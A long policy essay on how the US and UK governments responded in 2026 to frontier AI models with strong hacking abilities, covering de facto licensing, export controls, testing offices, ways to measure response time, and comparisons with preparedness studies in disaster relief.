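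People with very different politics called the events of June de facto licensing. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee used the phrase in a headline, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the Anthropic directive as the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed. The liberal Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though it thought the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

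The label fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable. OpenAI waited for permission, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale, which is more like a recall. There are also only two cases, and outsiders can't tell whether approval became routine without seeing the framework.

### Which mechanisms the record supports

The evidence most clearly supports the fear that voluntary practice becomes expected. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. The Next Web (2026) reports that industry representatives told Politico they were afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it retaliated. Complying with a request from a government that has just punished another company isn't really voluntary, even if the order describes it that way.

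Tillipman expected the pressure to come through government purchasing. An agency choosing between two AI products could give a higher score to the one whose developer had taken part in testing, and later refuse to consider products whose developers hadn't. A developer that never sells to the government could still face the requirement, because contractors that build its model into their products would pass the requirement on. Part of this is already in place, since CAISI agreed in March to help evaluate models for USAi, the platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. Tillipman doesn't show that any agency has required participation in the new framework, so the requirement remains a forecast.

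The evidence on definitions is mixed. Illinois used California's definition of a large frontier developer, written for transparency rules, to require annual audits. The draft Great American AI Act would use California's $500 million revenue threshold to decide who needs a licensed auditor. In November, less than 14 months after SB 53 became law, California officials recommended letting the state shut down a model in an emergency. The objection predicts this sequence. But SB 1047, which came before the milder SB 53, already included a shutdown requirement, and the Hugging Face attack happened between SB 53 and the new recommendations. Some Californian legislators wanted strong controls all along, and the attack gave them a new argument.

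The export controls are evidence against the mechanism, because removing a foothold in advance did not prevent the control. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department wrote a rule that would have added a category for model weights to its list of controlled exports. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. A year later, officials restricted Anthropic's models without that category, under rules that suited the case badly. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* explains that export controls assume something moves from one country to another, while these models usually stay on American servers and customers reach them over the internet.

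CAISI has shown little sign of seeking a larger role. It lost ground to the NSA during the year, and although members of Congress proposed giving it regulatory functions, no public evidence shows that it asked for them. UK AISI, a much larger office, has also stayed advisory, but Britain may be a weak comparison because it has less leverage over American companies.

It is harder to judge whether officials used data from voluntary testing. CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models appear to have had little effect on the export controls. OpenAI's case is more uncomfortable for supporters of voluntary testing. Officials could ask for a delay before the launch of GPT-5.6 because the company had told the government about the model in advance. Less openness might not have helped OpenAI for long, since the government could have acted after the release, as it did with Fable, but other companies could still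 reasonably conclude that they should tell the government less.

The record on large firms is mixed as well. The White House discussed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft while keeping it from the public, so the biggest developers knew rules that smaller ones had to guess. The government could also favour particular companies when it helped select trusted partners. But the two companies that lost sales in June were among the largest, and smaller rivals could keep selling.

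### Whether capacity led to control or its absence did

Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on emerging technology under Biden, blames the lack of preparation. He told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" because the administration had dismissed the risks. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays his view that the administration was overreacting to predictable safety concerns and approving models on the basis of "vibes". He also described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but both companies' models were available again within two weeks.

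Khan worked for the previous administration, so he has a reason to blame this one, and "no hiring" is an exaggeration. CAISI had experienced staff and had completed dozens of evaluations. But it was short of money, and decision-makers largely ignored it.

The government also had no settled rule for responding to test results. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, wrote that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and it thought the administration didn't know either. Capacity includes legal channels as well as staff. In June officials had testers, but they acted on the findings with export controls because those were available.

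A better-prepared government might have settled the argument over Fable sooner. CAISI could have tested Anthropic's claim about the jailbreak by giving the same tasks to Fable and to weaker models. If Anthropic was right, there was little reason for an 18-day ban. If it was wrong, the government would have had evidence to publish.

That assumes officials wanted an answer. They had been fighting Anthropic since February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and no test would have ended that feud. But the feud can't explain everything, because OpenAI had no such quarrel and still had to delay GPT-5.6. The new models' hacking abilities seem to have worried officials no matter which company made the models.

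A lack of capacity explains the export controls better than existing capacity does. The legal power came from export law, which wasn't created for AI, and officials apparently made little use of the testing office's work. The GPT-5.6 case partly supports the opposite reading, that capacity makes control easier, because a voluntary channel gave officials the chance to intervene early. Records showing which test results officials had when they made the two decisions would help settle the matter.

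Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that rejecting a mild, orderly process would leave the government to act through back channels and to improvise under pressure when a threat arrived. Two weeks later, the government improvised controls that took two models off the market. Trump had signed the order by then, but its testing framework was still two months from completion, so officials had no orderly process to use. This means r in the worked example is not small. A government that hasn't prepared can still impose drastic restrictions, and this one did so under a president who had promised not to regulate AI.

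Some of the industry drew the same lesson. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". According to LawAI, its own Mackenzie Arnold called after the summer's incidents for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next one. Arnold wants stronger rules than most companies do, but both Arnold and Lekas want the procedure settled in advance.

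### When a mild measure displaces a stronger one

Many safety advocates fear the opposite, that governments will adopt mild measures and stop there. Another Just Security article praises the June order's plan to measure hacking ability but calls its voluntary nature the main flaw, because a voluntary system can't bind a developer who would rather not take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly wrote that voluntary measures were a ceiling rather than a floor in the administration's policy.

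Harmless measures are most likely to become a foothold for control through federal override of state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on a national framework for AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In March 2026 the White House issued proposals for Congress. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises them as overriding state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies.

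The proposals are less sweeping than that sounds. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* counts seven parts, five of which call for new federal action on issues such as child safety and fraud. States would keep their powers over child protection, consumer fraud, zoning and their own use of AI. The deregulation mostly applies to rules on developing frontier AI, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois are rules of exactly this kind. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, the public would lose the transparency reports, the incident deadlines and the Illinois audits.

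The September accord could make such a bill easier to pass. Its signatories will hire auditors a year before audits become compulsory in Illinois, so a legislator could argue that the state law is no longer needed. But a company could leave the accord or never publish its auditor's findings, while the Illinois law requires companies to be audited and to publish the findings.

State laws haven't been displaced yet. Illinois's governor signed the state's law in July, after the federal order, and California began strengthening its own rules in September. The accord will test both fears. People who made the foothold objection will have been right if the White House makes the accord binding and adds approval of releases, while safety advocates will have been right if Congress leaves it voluntary and cites it as a reason to cancel state laws.

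### Safeguards and their price in speed

An expiry date addresses the fear that temporary measures never end. Congress could, for example, let a reporting duty lapse after five years unless lawmakers voted to renew it. Expiry suits duties on companies better than a testing office, whose best people would start looking for other jobs well before the date. Replacing them could take months, and the date might fall in the middle of an emergency. Congress could avoid most of that delay by making the office permanent and letting only the duties expire.

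Limits on the use of data would make companies more willing to share it. Obernolte's bill on CAISI already includes one, since it would bar the government from using companies' disclosures for regulation. But if testers found something dangerous, the agency with the power to act would have to obtain the evidence again from another source, which might take weeks. An exception for imminent danger to life would avoid that delay, though officials could stretch it. Requiring them to notify Congress in writing each time they used the exception would make it harder to stretch.

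The June order is a poor model for a bar on approval powers. An effective bar would have to be in a statute, cover every legal authority, including export controls and government purchasing, and give companies the right to enforce it in court. Of the safeguards, this one would slow the government's response the most, because if a model really could help someone build a weapon, the government would have to persuade the developer or wait for Congress to pass a law.

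A narrow emergency power may therefore protect developers better than a complete bar on such powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and calls the June system the "worst version" of licensing. Opponents such as Sacks would probably see an emergency power as a foothold for control. But export controls have already given the government a broad and poorly defined version of this power, which a statute could narrow as well as authorise.

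Published criteria would have helped both companies in June. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret but wants the method and the standard to be public, with the classified details in an annex. Such criteria take months to write, and they wouldn't cover an unforeseen ability until officials amended them. Developers might also aim for scores just below the threshold. Once the criteria exist, though, they save time, because a company knows what to fix and officials don't have to invent a standard during a crisis.

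Court review need not delay an urgent decision. A law could let a restriction take effect at once and end after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. The government would need staff ready to explain technical and classified evidence to a judge within that time. The courts may require something like this anyway. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme before that question is settled.

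None of these safeguards prevents displacement, and a complete bar on approval powers could make it worse by ruling out stronger action later. An override of state law needs a separate condition. Congress could keep a state's reporting or audit duty in force until a federal duty on the same subject takes effect, and revive it if the federal duty lapses. Companies would have to comply with several sets of rules for longer, but no incident would go unreported because of a gap between state and federal law.

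## How to measure whether existing capacity shortens response times

Court review, limits on data use and bars on approval powers can slow a government in an emergency. Supporters of capacity building accept some delay because they expect testers, reporting rules and trained officials to save more time than these safeguards take. Checking this requires dates that governments seldom publish and an estimate of what would have happened without the capacity.

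### The five stages of a response

Response time, counted from when the danger first appears, is the sum of five stages, shown here with invented lengths.

| Stage | What ends it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Somebody notices the capability or incident | 5 |
| Report | The news reaches the government | 15 |
| Assess | Testers establish how dangerous it is | 30 |
| Decide | Someone with authority chooses a response | 60 |
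| Act | The countermeasure works where people need it | 90 |
| Total | | 200 |

Suppose a bigger testing office cuts the assessment from 30 days to 10. The whole response then takes 180 days instead of 200, a saving of only 10%. Even an instant assessment would save just 15%. Halving the time officials take to decide would save as much, and might require little more than settling beforehand who has the authority to make the decision.

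The sum is also accurate only if each stage starts when the one before it ends. In practice, some of the work overlaps, and capacity shortens a response only at a stage that others are waiting for. Suppose officials can't decide until the testers have finished and government lawyers have worked out which powers apply. If the lawyers need 30 days and start on the same day as the testers, cutting the tests to 10 days saves no time.

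Overlapping steps can also shorten a response, even if each step takes just as long. If a software company can do 40 days of work on a fix while officials are still deciding, the response takes 160 days instead of 200.

Governments have the least influence over detection, because the developer usually sees the first signs. OpenAI took nearly two months to connect the early signs of the Hugging Face attack to its own models, and no government office could have shortened that delay without access to the company's logs.

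### How much AI improves during the wait

The value of a saved day depends on how fast AI is improving. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If a response takes d days, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of:

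2^(d/110)

In 60 days, a little over half its doubling time, the horizon grows by about 46%. Over all 200 days, it grows to about three and a half times its original length. In the 20 days that faster testing saves, it grows by about 13%.

METR's tasks are mostly software, so they are only a rough guide to AI's hacking ability and a worse one to its ability in biology. UK AISI tracks hacking separately. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and had shortened that to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two new models then beat the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

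A 200-day response lasted about 0.8 doubling times at the old rate and lasts 1.4 at the February rate. A government can therefore respond in as many days as it did a year ago and still face a much more capable model by the time it finishes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect new AI abilities to have large effects only slowly, so they would probably prefer a different benchmark for response times. They might use the time attackers take to start using an ability, which could be much longer than the time developers take to build it. Governments can serve both sides by publishing response times in days and letting readers choose the comparison.

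### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Researchers can only estimate indirectly how much time a testing office saves, because they cannot observe the same event both with and without the office. Every indirect method can mislead.

One method is to compare response times in similar countries, such as Britain and the United States. Britain has a larger testing office, but that office also has closer links to the rest of the government, and British ministers weren't feuding with Anthropic. Any of these differences could explain a faster response. The American and British offices, CAISI and UK AISI, also have an agreement to share research and model testing, as Transformer notes. If British results speed up the American response, the gap in response times will understate what the British office achieves.

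Comparing one country's response times before and after it builds an office avoids differences between countries, but the events differ. Suppose a government took 200 days to respond to one model and, after opening the office, 120 days to respond to the next. The office may have shortened the response, or the second model may have alarmed more people. Later models may also be harder to test, which would hide an improvement.

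Timed drills come closest to repeating the same event. A government could plant the same harmless flaw in the networks of 20 agencies, give ten randomly chosen agencies a model good at finding flaws, and count the days until each agency fixes the flaw. But people who know they are in a drill may try harder than usual, and they face no pressure from companies, newspapers or the president. Drills therefore measure the speed of testing and repairs better than the speed of political decisions.

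Researchers can also compare agencies within one government during a real event. But the agencies that get a new tool first are often the ones best able to use it, so the comparison can make the tool look more useful than it is.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave the model to more than 40 organisations so they could look for flaws in their own systems. The public record contains enough dates to reconstruct most of the response in the United States and Britain.

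| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | March | No public date |
| Public announcement | 7 April | 7 April |
| Access | NSA by 19 April, CAISI by 21 April, CISA about 10 June | UK AISI by 15 April |
| Testing | Reportedly under way by 21 April | Results by 15 April |
| Briefing | Banks on 7 April, agencies' technology chiefs in early May | Businesses on 15 April |
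| Protective action | Binding directive on 10 June, with compliance due by 7 December | Advice to businesses on 15 April |

American officials knew about the model before the announcement, but it isn't clear for how long. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials. Fortune (2026) put the warning at least a month before 10 April. The public learned of the model on 26 March through an accidental leak, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

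The measured response time depends heavily on the starting date. On 7 April, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large banks to make sure they knew about the risk. Bessent and Powell responded the same day if the count starts at the announcement, but took about four weeks if it starts in early March.

They were also lucky, because many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). IFP calls the meeting with the bankers impromptu, and says the White House hastily set up a task force in the days after the release even though people had been warning for over a year that models were nearing this level. A quick response can be due to luck, so it isn't always evidence of capacity.

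UK AISI, Britain's testing office, had results within eight days of the announcement. Two ministers cited them on 15 April in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which described the model as substantially better at attacking computers than any UK AISI had assessed before.

Existing capacity almost certainly saved time here. UK AISI had been building hacking tests since 2023. One was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, an attack the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. No earlier model had done so, and the next best averaged 16 steps. A government that began designing such a network in April would have had neither the test nor earlier scores for comparison.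 However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

It is less clear that the fast assessment made anybody safer sooner. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take the same precautions they would against ordinary attacks, such as getting certified under a government security scheme and joining a free service that warns of possible attacks. Ministers could have given that advice on Anthropic's word alone. But the tests gave independent confirmation, which may have made businesses more likely to listen. The government could check this by comparing how many businesses joined the warning service in the weeks before and after the letter.

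The letter didn't compel anyone to act, either. It referred to a cybersecurity bill that was still before Parliament and to an action plan that ministers had not yet published.

The American government took 64 days to issue a binding order. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the minor ones. Agencies must fix the worst flaws within three days, but they have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). FedRAMP (2026) gave cloud services until 7 December to adopt matching rules.

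That date is 244 days after the announcement, and almost three quarters of that time is spent waiting for agencies and suppliers to comply. If CISA had issued the directive on the day of the announcement, the whole response would have been 26% shorter. At METR's rate, 244 days is more than two doublings. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, both before the deadline for responding to their predecessor.

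Mythos Preview may not be the only reason for the directive, which updates and combines two older ones that CISA might have revised anyway. But according to Inside Privacy, CISA connected the directive with AI, which uncovers more flaws and leaves less time to fix them.

### Agencies with and without access

CISA, which helps protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure, had to wait for Mythos Preview while other agencies were using it. Axios reported on 19 April that the NSA had the model. The NSA's British counterparts had access through UK AISI, so the testing office was useful to other agencies as well as its own testers. On 21 April, Axios reported that CISA still lacked access, although an Anthropic official said the company had briefed the agency on what the model could do.

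CISA got full access to Mythos Preview about 10 June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). That was at least 52 days after the NSA, or about half of METR's doubling time. The White House still hadn't given CISA clear guidance on how to use the model.

Agencies with access seem to have benefited quickly. *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (Capacity, 2026) relays an Associated Press report of that test. This suggests that CISA could have found serious flaws in April. But flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and without figures on how many each agency repaired, and when, nobody can say how much the delay reduced protection. The NSA also employs many expert hackers, so it would probably have found more flaws than CISA even if both had received the model on the same day.

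The reason for CISA's delay isn't certain. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios could not establish whether that slowed it down. The administration's feud with Anthropic doesn't fully explain the delay, because the NSA belongs to the department that had declared the company a supply chain risk.

Officials who run other agencies' computer systems blamed the White House. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cites five people who said the national cyber director's office had not briefed agencies properly on the model. One said the office had largely kept agencies from making their own decisions about AI models. Anthropic eventually briefed the agencies itself in early May. Another source was less critical of the office, which had lobbied for wider access in some cases.

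If the critics are right, these agencies were waiting for a decision, and more testers at CAISI would not have got them the model any sooner. CISA apparently didn't wait for access before preparing its directive, which it issued at about the time the model arrived. One of Washington Technology's sources warned that access was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it. Some officials had stopped waiting and were working with companies to install fixes faster.

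That may have been the best use of their time, because repairs were already slow before Mythos. In 2024 organisations fully fixed 38% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and in 2025 they fixed a smaller share, according to Verizon figures reported by Tenable, a security company. A model that finds more flaws gives the same repair teams more work.

A government can also lose access to models after it has built the capacity to use them, and an office that can test a model in eight days can't start until it has the model. UK AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the American export controls in June, which applied to Mythos 5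 but not the Preview, also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries.

### What disaster relief agencies have estimated

Relief agencies have been trying for more than ten years to measure the value of preparation. In a study paid for by the British aid ministry, the Boston Consulting Group examined 49 investments by UNICEF and the World Food Programme (WFP) in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan (UNICEF/WFP, 2015). The investments included emergency stocks, staff training and the repair of an airstrip.

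The consultants estimated the cost and length of an emergency response with and without each investment. For example, an agency that stocks imported food before a disaster can bring it in cheaply by sea. The consultants assumed that an agency without a stock would order the food after the disaster and fly it in, and they counted the extra days and dollars. They made cautious assumptions, for example that food prices would not rise in the emergency.

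The investments cost $5.6 million and would save an estimated $12 million. Repairing the airstrip in Chad cost $680,000 and would save $5.2 million by making helicopters unnecessary in the rainy season. Time savings ranged from 2 to 50 days and averaged 10, according to WFP (2017). About a quarter of the investments did not earn back their cost, so judged by money alone, those were not no-regret measures.

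The agencies repeated the exercise in 2017, and WFP published an update this year (Meyer, Calo and Sen, 2026, *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study*).

| Study | Investments | Where | Saved per dollar | Average days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49 | Chad, Madagascar, Pakistan | $2.10 | 10 |
| 2017 | 35 | Myanmar, Niger, Uganda | $2.60 | 14 |
| 2026 | 19 | Eight countries and global programmes | $3.40 | 25 |

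None of these studies compared disasters where agencies had prepared with similar ones where they had not. The 2026 study used the actual costs of responses that benefited from an investment, but experts had to judge what would have happened without it. WFP's country offices supplied the data, and WFP hopes donors will pay for more preparation. It also chose cases partly because they had good data and a realistic comparison, so they may not be typical.

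The figures only weakly support WFP's conclusion that it has become 11 days faster since the 2017 study, because the studies covered different investments in different places and the latest one used a different averaging method. For example, storing food close to likely disasters saved 65 days, while helping governments pack and track supplies saved only 5. A different mix of cases could therefore change the average by weeks even if WFP had not become any faster.

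The savings also can't simply be added together. UNICEF/WFP warned that emergency stocks achieve little if staff are untrained or the agency has no agreements with local partners. Similarly, a fast AI test achieves little if the decision that follows is slow. The consultants stopped measuring when an agency handed supplies to its partners, so their figures don't show when anyone ate the food. A study of AI policy would have a similar gap if it stopped measuring when an office published its test results.

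Floods and droughts are easier to plan for than dangerous AI because they keep happening. WFP could use 25 years of disaster records to estimate how often each country would need its help. No such record exists for AI emergencies, so an office can estimate how many days it would save in one but not how many to expect.

The most useful part of the research for AI is about decisions. WFP sometimes sets aside money and agrees to release it when a forecast crosses a threshold, such as a certain river level. The money is available within minutes instead of months, and people can receive cash before the flood. In Bangladesh and Peru, such schemes saved an average of 59 days.

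A government could likewise agree that once a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, CISA automatically gets a budget, guidance on using the model and, if the developer has agreed, access to it. That would shorten the decision stage, which extra testers can't do. But a badly chosen threshold would waste money. Meyer and colleagues cite studies of early action in several countries in which the benefits ranged from 0.46 to 7.1 times the cost, so some schemes lost money.

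There is also some evidence that practice helps. Emergency simulations and a pool of short-term staff in Malawi saved an average of 14 days. That result comes from two activities in one country and depends on the same expert guesses, so it is a reason to run drills but not to assume they work.

### What governments should record

Even official documents differ on basic dates. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, gives 14 April as the day Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, a week after the announcement. California's response time is 14 days if measured from that date and 21 if measured from the announcement. Officials should therefore record dates as events happen and state what each date refers to.

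They should also record when somebody with power discussed a warning, not just when it arrived. In a podcast by the law firm Skadden, partner Nicola Kerr-Shaw describes investigating cyberattacks and finding that the company's board had heard about the weakness six months earlier but had never really discussed it.

Drills should be hard enough to be realistic. Kerr-Shaw's colleague David Simon suggests that companies rehearse several incidents at once, with their repair teams already overloaded, and recalls the British government's view that companies should plan for four weeks without the internet. A government that rehearses a single incident when its staff have little else to handle will learn little about how it would cope with several at once.

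A testing office could make itself look fast by treating every new model as an emergency. To discourage this, some drills should use a harmless model, and a justified decision to do nothing should count as a completed response. Skeptics have good reason to insist on this, since they expect most alarms to be false.

Before an emergency happens, the office should estimate how long each stage of the response would take if the office didn't exist. An estimate written afterwards is too easy to adjust in the office's favour.

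For each dangerous model or incident, governments should record the dates on which:

- the developer first noticed the danger, and first told an official
- each agency asked for access, and received it
- testers had their first usable result
- someone with the power to act discussed that result, and made a decision
- the countermeasure was working in half of the affected systems, and in 90% of them.

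For each drill, they should record:

- how long each stage took, and which stage the others were waiting for
- whether testers found the danger that the organisers had planted, and whether they raised a false alarm about a harmless model
- how much longer the response took when a key official was absent
- how teams with the capacity compared with teams without it, if the organisers assigned them at random.
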